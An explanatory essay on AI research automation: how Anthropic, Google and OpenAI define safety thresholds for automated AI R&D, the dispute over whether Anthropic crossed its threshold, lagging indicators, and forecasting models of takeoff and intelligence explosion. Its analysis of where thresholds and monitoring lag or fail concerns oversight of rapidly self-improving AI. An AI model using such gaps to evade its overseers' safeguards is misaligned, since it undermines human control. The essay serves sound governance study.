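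Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. Anthropic's trend changed by a similar amount in late 2025, so the cause may be the same. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025. METR thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

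If METR is right about AI's role, one can run Kwa's calculation in reverse. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Since growth in training compute has not sped up, the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as effective, which is the square of that range. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because a faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

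Cotra stresses that this is a serial uplift, which Anthropic probably could not have matched however many people it hired. Under Greenblatt's weights, without the adjustment for harder discoveries, an uplift of only about 5.3 would double overall progress. People disagree about how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute, though Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of pace already rules out the strictest limits on this.

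An uplift of 10 is hard to get from code alone. Under Kwa's simple formula, researchers who spend half their time coding and get no AI help with the rest would need to produce a hundred times as much code, and Anthropic's last published figure was eight times. Either AI has begun to speed up much of the other half of their work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, or the uplift is well below 10 and something else has contributed more to the faster pace than METR believes.

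## The units written into company safety thresholds

Estimates of the pace of research also matter because AI companies' safety policies refer to them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each name a level of automated AI research at which they should strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic and Google both say that an AI that speeds up AI research could quickly lead to much more powerful models, along with dangers such as help with building weapons. But the companies define the level in different units, so the same AI system could be above one company's threshold and below another's.

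### The wordings in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The policy gives two routes to the threshold. The substitution route is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost. The unit on this route is the person, scaled up to the whole research staff, with a limit on cost.

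The acceleration route uses calendar time as its unit, since Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

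Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, has two separate levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The unit is again calendar time, but the framework doesn't specify how large the speedup must be. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Here the unit is a team with a fixed budget. "Any team" could mean every team or at least one, which matters a lot if some teams' work is much easier to automate than others'.

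OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also has two levels. A model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The unit is one extra worker per researcher. A model is Critical if it meets either of two tests. One is a "superhuman" research-scientist agent, which compares an AI with an individual. The other is reaching a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

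OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework to classify the model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Google recommends stricter protection against theft for the automation level than for the acceleration level. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the model would gain less. Anthropic's planned measures include logging all critical AI development and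 using AI to search the logs for threats. It also recommends stronger steps for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to taking them on its own.

### A system that is ten times as fast and ten times as expensive

A hypothetical case shows how much the unit matters. A research team does a year's work for $10 million, including experiments. An AI system does the same work equally well in a tenth of the time for $100 million.

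| Threshold | Unit | Does the system cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Whole research staff, at up to five times the cost | No, it costs too much |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Calendar time, twice the pace | Only if it takes over most of the work that sets the pace |
| Google, automation | A team at comparable total cost | No, it costs too much |
| Google, acceleration | Calendar time, no number | Perhaps, if Google uses it widely |
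| OpenAI, High | One assistant per researcher | Probably, if researchers can all use it |
| OpenAI, Critical: research scientist | An individual | Unclear, because it is superhuman in speed but not in quality |
| OpenAI, Critical: new generation | Calendar time, five times the pace | Only if it takes over nearly all of that work |

The system fails both tests that include a cost limit, regardless of its speed. If it cost three times as much as the team, it would meet Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's. The result also depends on whether the company uses the list price of tokens or its own cost of producing them. If the whole $100 million were for tokens at list price, and the developer could produce them for 40% of that, the system would cost the developer $40 million, four times as much as the team, and would no longer exceed Anthropic's limit.

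The tests based on calendar time depend on how much of the company's work the system does. Suppose developing a new generation of model is a series of steps, and the system takes over steps that used to fill a share f of the time, doing them ten times as fast. Development then takes 1 − 0.9f of its former time. It is twice as fast when f is 5/9 (56%) and five times as fast when f is 8/9 (89%). A system that replaced one team out of many would cross neither threshold, unless the other teams had been waiting for that team.

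The system could also be too expensive for the company to use so widely. Running it all year would produce ten teams' work for $1 billion. A company with 100 such teams already spends $1 billion on them, so it would have to double its spending to get a tenth more work done. It would do better to use the system only on the few steps that delay everyone else's work.

A cost limit makes sense if the danger is that AI will replace researchers in large numbers, since a company has little reason to replace them at ten times the price. It makes less sense if the danger is speed, because a company in a close race might pay ten times as much to finish first. A system at that price would not meet the substitution route or Google's automation level until its price fell. If the price halved each year, the system would come within Anthropic's limit after one year but would take more than three years to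 match the cost of the human team.

### Why Anthropic changed its unit

Anthropic has changed its wording several times. In March 2025, it set one threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and another at a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling". The entry-level threshold used the individual as its unit. By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Its evidence included the staff survey about replacing a colleague.

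Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new text described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic said it meant the pace, and called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

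An example in the Anthropic policy helps show how much the two readings differ. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

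Under Greenblatt's weights from the previous section, with no extra compute for experiments, researchers would need to become about 7.4 times (3^(1/0.55)) as productive to achieve that. If their productivity only doubled, algorithms would improve 1.46 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.23 times as fast.

The choice of reading made a practical difference in spring 2026. The median respondent to Anthropic's March poll reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Taken at face value, that figure would have met a threshold of doubled productivity before Anthropic published its clarification, while Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 would not have.

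In July, Anthropic ruled out another reading of its threshold. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, and that without AI's help they would now improve by only 5, because the easy discoveries are gone. If AI's help keeps the rate at 10, AI has doubled what the pace would otherwise be. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which in this example would require 20 points a year. Its reason is that progress might continue at the same rate, and it wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which progress keeps getting faster. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

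The threshold therefore does not measure research speed-up. AI could account for half of a company's progress, and the company would remain below the threshold as long as its overall pace stayed the same.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered its models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic did not think the pace had doubled but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reason was that its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum to show further improvement.

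According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in the August report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor well below 2, and METR thought it understated the acceleration.

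A gap of 0.03 is also far too small to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, given METR's later range of 1.3 to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

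The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra based this on METR's findings on the pace up to October and the text of the policy.

Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its planned initial public offering. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones.

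A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also took account of the progress Anthropic expected from later models.

### Why a change of pace is noticed late

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score appears only after researchers have had their ideas, tested them and trained a model. Scores also vary randomly between models, so the trend has to be measured over many months.

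Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January, and a company measures it as an average over the past twelve months. The measured pace is 1.5 times the old one at the end of June and twice the old one at the end of December. By then the company has made progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. If models also reflect research from six months earlier, the measured pace does not double until the end of the following June.

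A company can run a capability test as soon as a model is ready, without waiting for a trend to appear. OpenAI recognises this difference in its definition of Critical, which labels the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and the faster generation of models a lagging one. But a capability test gives early warning only if the company sets the bar low enough. In November 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, so the model would still have been below the threshold on the substitution route alone.

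The older entry-level threshold would have given an earlier warning. Anthropic was already struggling to rule it out in February, nine months before it said it had met the new threshold. That warning might have come too early, since METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk. But in its review of the February report, METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators.

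Capability tests are becoming less useful for this purpose as models reach the top of the scale. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A company's own pace cannot saturate in this way, and it includes the effect of everything the company does with its models. Google also treats its own pace as evidence because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, although outsiders might work harder than Google to get dangerous help from a model in other fields.

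Google's acceleration level is especially prone to delay, because a model reaches it only once progress has accelerated. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model reaches the level. These can be based on test results and expert judgement.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" deals with the delay more directly by letting the company act on a forecast. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a trend. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects or when. OpenAI's thresholds have a similar problem. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only category in the safety report for GPT-5.5 that no outside organisation had evaluated.

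## How forecasting models turn AI workers into research effort

A company that acts on what it expects future AI systems to do, as Anthropic now does, has to estimate how much research those systems will do. Forecasting models first calculate how many copies of an AI a company's chips can run, then convert the copies into an amount of research effort, and finally work out how fast that effort would improve AI. Each stage converts one unit into another, and the conversions are much less certain than the number of chips.

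### The growth law and the returns to research

Most of these models use the growth law given earlier:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort, β measures how much harder improvements get as software advances, and λ is the parallelisation exponent.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

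In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of the AI, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so this rate rises as software improves. The rate falls if r is below 1 and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson give the example of an AI that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AIs.

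| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

In the second case, all the doublings together take only eight months, however many there are. Physical limits would stop real progress before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

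Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 3, the whole series is over in 2.7 months. A value of r below 1 rules out an explosion but not rapid progress. If the first doubling again takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare that with the yearly progress of frontier AI when they wrote, including gains from better and more plentiful hardware.

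### Counting past researchers by heads or by spending

To estimate r, forecasters need to know how much research effort produced past progress. Economists faced this problem long before AI, and they either count researchers or divide research spending by wages. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors used the second method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found, as Cunningham and colleagues note, that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

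The two counts differ when researchers' pay changes. Suppose a field's headcount doubles, its average pay rises by half while wages elsewhere stay the same, and its software becomes four times as efficient. Measured by headcount, effort doubled and r is 2. Measured by spending divided by the general wage, effort tripled and r is about 1.3. The estimate of 1.3 is better if the extra pay attracted more able researchers, and the estimate of 2 is better if employers were only bidding for the same people.

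AI makes the problem worse because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the price of computing falls rapidly while wages do not. If a company spends the same amount on tokens two years in a row while the price per token falls tenfold, a forecaster who divides that spending by wages will find no change in AI research effort, while one who divides it by the price of tokens will find a tenfold increase. The true change depends on how much research the extra tokens produce, which is what the forecaster was trying to find out.

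### The superhuman coder

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, defines a milestone called the superhuman coder instead of counting tokens. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* says these tasks include implementing experiments but not choosing them.

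A company with 200 research engineers would thus have 6,000 agents, each coding 30 times as fast as a person. Together they would supply as many worker-hours of coding as 180,000 people, or 900 times as many as the company's own staff. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, their output would be 30 × √30, or about 164, times that of the staff. If the company instead ran 900 agents per engineer, all at human speed, the worker-hours would be the same, but the output would be only 30 times that of the staff, and the system would also fail the definition.

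The compute limit can affect the date as much as ability does. An AI that wrote code well enough but needed half the company's budget would not qualify as a superhuman coder. If its running costs fell threefold a year, it would qualify about two years later, even if its code did not improve.

The AI 2027 forecasters predicted what would happen after this milestone by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to reach the next one, then dividing that time by a multiplier for AI's help. The result therefore depends mostly on how they converted coding agents into that multiplier. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they acknowledge that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

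The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, shows how sensitive such forecasts are to which inputs they count. With median parameters and accelerating time horizons, the group's earlier model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model's forecast was December 2031. About a year of the delay came from counting experiment compute as an input to software progress, where the earlier model had counted only labour. Another two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before the milestone, partly because the earlier model had assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find.

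### Separate units for coding and taste

The AI Futures Model also replaced the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI that could do the work of all a company's human coders, using 5% of the company's compute, without slowing the company down. The definition no longer requires 30 times the speed or 30 times the numbers. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, must match the best human researcher's taste using 1% of the compute. This share of compute is smaller because companies now put less labour into choosing experiments than into coding them.

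The model gets from chips to research effort in five steps:

1. It divides the company's compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running automated coders.
2. It converts the coders' share into labour on each coding task that AI can do, and adds the human coders. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI does worst hold back the total.
3. It raises the total to a power of about 0.5, so that a hundred times as many coders count as coders who are ten times as fast.
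4. It combines this labour with experiment compute to find how much experimentation the company can do.
5. It multiplies the result by research taste, the value the company gets from each experiment, and puts this research effort into the growth law.

The model predicts when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, so forecasters must choose how long a horizon is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was unsure whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. The date also depends on the shape of the trend, and Kokotajlo preferred to assume that each doubling of the horizon gets easier. Assuming a constant doubling time would have made his date for the automated coder five years later, 2034, or 2030 if he used the faster doubling seen since 2024.

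Once AI has automated coding, further progress depends mainly on research taste, because extra coders soon run short of compute for their experiments. The AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, which it calls a taste-only singularity. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency), while β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.315. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.79, so each doubling of AI's help takes 20% longer than the last. This ratio plays the same role as r, but for better experiments instead of more copies. It was above 1 in 38% of the simulations that used Eli Lifland's parameters.

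The model's scale for taste is based on human researchers. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. The scale continues upwards at nearly the same rate, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much from each experiment, although nobody has ever observed a researcher that far above the median.

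METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032, and it does not require fully automated coding or superhuman taste to get there. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. A forecast of great change within a decade therefore does not depend on the taste scale, although the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios do.

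### From training chips to millions of copies

Eth and Davidson begin with the chips a company used to train its latest model. Once training ends, the company can use them to run copies of the model. Suppose it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, or about 1.7 million tokens a second. Running a model takes roughly a third as much computation per token as training it, so the same chips could generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 520,000 copies at ten tokens a second each, provided the chips work as efficiently as they did in training.

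This agrees with Eth and Davidson's estimate of probably hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, which they expected to grow to many millions within a few years. Bigger models take more compute to run, but training compute grows faster than the compute each copy uses. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data, a hundredfold increase in training compute means each copy takes ten times as much compute to run, so the chips can run ten times as many copies.

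The number of human experts that AI copies can match depends on how long each copy takes to do an expert's work. If the first AI able to do the whole job had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson think efficiency gains would soon close such a gap. They guess that the extra labour would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

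These forecasting models also treat greater ability as if it were more copies. If a more capable AI does as much research as twice as many copies of the old one, they count that as a doubling of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two. In its model, greater efficiency raises the amount of research an AI does per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, if only people can still do a tenth of them, a company gains little from adding millions more copies to do the rest.

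Eth and Davidson argue that whether progress explodes depends on r. Their best evidence comes from image recognition, for which Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjusted upwards for improvements that these figures omit, such as better use of a model after training, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

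For its image-recognition estimate, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. If each of them also got more done every year, for instance because they had more chips, effort grew faster than the head count. If it had grown 1.5 times as fast, r would be 0.93 instead of 1.4, putting it below the dividing line. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with the caveat that the data are limited.

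### How far labour can replace experiment compute

Even an r well above 1 may not produce explosive growth if research also needs chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu count the AI workforce as A·K/c, where K is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI that can fully replace a researcher. They add human researchers and combine the total with research compute in the CES formula. With hardware fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

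| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1: labour replaces compute easily | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1 divided by labour's weight |
| Below 1: labour replaces compute poorly | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, the condition in the middle row is that r exceeds 1.8. Only the highest of Epoch AI's five central estimates meets it. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

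Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour are good substitutes and σ is high. This method gave a σ of 2.58. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

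The estimates conflict because a unit of compute became cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of them per employee, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so the companies could not run more of these experiments per researcher even with the extra chips.

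Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

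The right unit depends on whether small experiments can predict what happens in large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers to design experiments more carefully and stop them sooner. But these savings shrink if the experiments worth running grow along with the models.

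A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling may be very high. The AI Futures Model's median assumption corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. If compute starts with a weight of 0.45, unlimited labour could raise effort about 170-fold at that σ, but only 2.2-fold at a σ of 0.5. The AI Futures Project's 90% range for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, which covers nearly all of the disagreement.

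### Putting TasteVal's trend into the models

Until recently, forecasters used their own judgement to set the rate at which AI's research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that judgement with the trend in their compute multiplier, which compares the GPU time experts and AIs need to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters for the AI Futures Model implied about 8 points per doubling.

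| Forecast | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations assume that the trend continues, that it is as fast in frontier research as on small tasks with one GPU, and that abilities TasteVal does not test, such as choosing a problem, improve at the same rate. The 95% interval for the trend is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 points that the new figure replaced, so TasteVal's data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original parameters.

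The same runs also show a much slower trend: the final score relative to the experts' doubles only every 14.6 months. At the index's past rates of increase, each doubling corresponds to roughly 16 to 22 points, which is two to three times slower than Kokotajlo assumed. Entering this trend into the model in the same way would lower the probability of a taste-only singularity to below 51% and delay the arrival of superintelligence beyond 2030.5. The same experiments could therefore move the forecast earlier or later, depending on the unit.

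The compute multiplier is a better match than the final-score trend for what the model calls taste. Final scores rise slowly partly because improvements get harder to find late in a project. The growth law already accounts for that through β, so using the final-score trend too would count the same difficulty twice. A researcher who needs half as many experiments also has fewer to code, which is close to the model's idea of getting twice as much from each experiment.

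But the slower trend is still a reason for caution about the 4.6 figure. The compute multiplier doubled more slowly when Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short, so its doubling rate depends partly on how flat the score curves are after 40 GPU-hours. Nobody has measured how flat they are for a frontier laboratory's projects. If they are steeper there, the multiplier would grow more slowly for the same models.

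Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their trend in Cunningham and colleagues' model of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips from outside. Suppose one extra point on the capabilities index raises research effort by a small fraction x. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1, so software efficiency eventually rises by x as well, which adds 6.5x points to the index. This feedback loop sustains itself if 6.5x is more than 1, which requires each point to add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic staff's reported fourfold productivity gain, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, comes to only 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

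The 9% comes from staff's reports of their own productivity. TasteVal's trend adds a separate gain of 15.1% per point in what each unit of experiment compute can achieve. In a fully automated laboratory, better AI researchers and better use of experiments would together sustain the loop for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

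## Which unit the takeoff argument depends on

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues reply that automating research is not enough to cause one, because ideas may get harder to find or another input may run short.

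The full argument has five premises, and each needs its own unit.

| Premise | Unit | What could still prevent a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace human research labour at a price a laboratory would pay | Money, including experiments | The laboratory may have too few chips to run many AIs |
| The laboratory can run very many AI researchers, or very fast ones | Copies and serial speed, for the chips it has | The AIs may spend their time waiting for experiments |
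| More labour speeds up progress while experiment compute stays fixed | Progress per unit of experiment compute | Ideas may get harder to find faster than labour grows |
| The gains outrun the growing difficulty of ideas | Returns to research effort | Each round of improvement may take years |
| All this happens within months | Calendar time | The new abilities may be of little use outside AI research |

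### Replacing researchers at a price a laboratory would pay

A laboratory that replaces people with AI pays for the AI's experiments as well as its tokens, so the price has to include both. METR notes that its expenditure horizon will be undefined once agents outperform people at every budget. METR says that if this became true across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions, including Ajeya Cotra's "parity" milestone.

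On the blog Planned Obsolescence, though, Cotra defines the milestones by how a field's progress would change if the field lost all its people or all its AIs, not by money. A field reaches adequacy when AIs could make some progress with no people at all, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when losing the people would speed progress up, because people would only get in the way.

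The two losses need not add up to 100%. A farm without machines might lose more than 90% of its yield, but without people it would lose everything, so farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years later. Supremacy would follow within another year, because at parity millions of AI researchers would do the work that thousands of people do now.

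A laboratory could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose AI does 95% of a laboratory's tasks at a tenth of the human price, but only people can choose what to work on. AI would outperform people at every budget on nearly every task, yet research would stop without people. Now suppose AI can do every task, but at three times the human price, and the laboratory runs ten times as many AIs as the number of people it could ever hire. The laboratory might be past parity even though people were still cheaper at every budget.

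AIs that do research at the same price as humans do not by themselves increase the amount of research a laboratory can buy. A laboratory that spends $100 million on human researchers would get the same amount of work by spending that money on AIs. To get ten times as much work for the same money, it would need AIs that do the work at a tenth of the price.

AI runs still need chips, even when they cost very little. In TasteVal, where AIs and experts designed experiments with equal GPU time, an expert's run cost about 32 times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5. A laboratory could therefore buy about 32 AI runs for the price of one expert's, but they would use about 1,280 GPU-hours instead of 40.

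### How many copies the chips can run

In a takeoff that lasts months, a laboratory mostly has to use the chips it already has. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) describes a future company that uses 2 million of its 10 million H100 GPUs to run AI researchers. If an AI working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100, those 2 million GPUs could run 10 million AIs at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed.

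Both workforces put in the same number of human-speed hours. But with a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the 200,000 fast AIs would produce about seven times as much as the 10 million slow ones. Greenblatt and Lifland add that the first AIs able to do the job may need so much computation that a company can run only fewer, slower copies.

A chip that is running an AI researcher can't be used for experiments at the same time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Without knowing the share itself, we can't tell how much compute the experiments lost, but the share can grow 100-fold again only if it is still below 1%.

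### Three companies with the same compute

Greenblatt and Lifland devised a thought experiment about what happens when labour grows but total compute doesn't. It has three companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a frontier AI company | A frontier AI company's staff after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
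| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it automates its research, with 200,000 AIs that each do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

Greenblatt's SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its staff. He guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also multiplies working time by 50, and it multiplies staff by more than five, so it should speed up progress at least as much as going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows it. That suggests a speed-up of at least 10 times, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20.

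This is an argument from symmetry. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be barely faster, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at exactly the amount human companies have. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, a human company would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They would be wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers would hardly help, and people might be making the same mistake about AutomatedCorp.

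Greenblatt's guess also fits the simple formula from earlier sections. After allowing for duplicated work, the thought experiment raises or lowers effective labour by a factor of about 160. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, this speeds up or slows down research on algorithms by a factor of 16 (160^0.55), before counting any difference in quality.

### Where the symmetry may break

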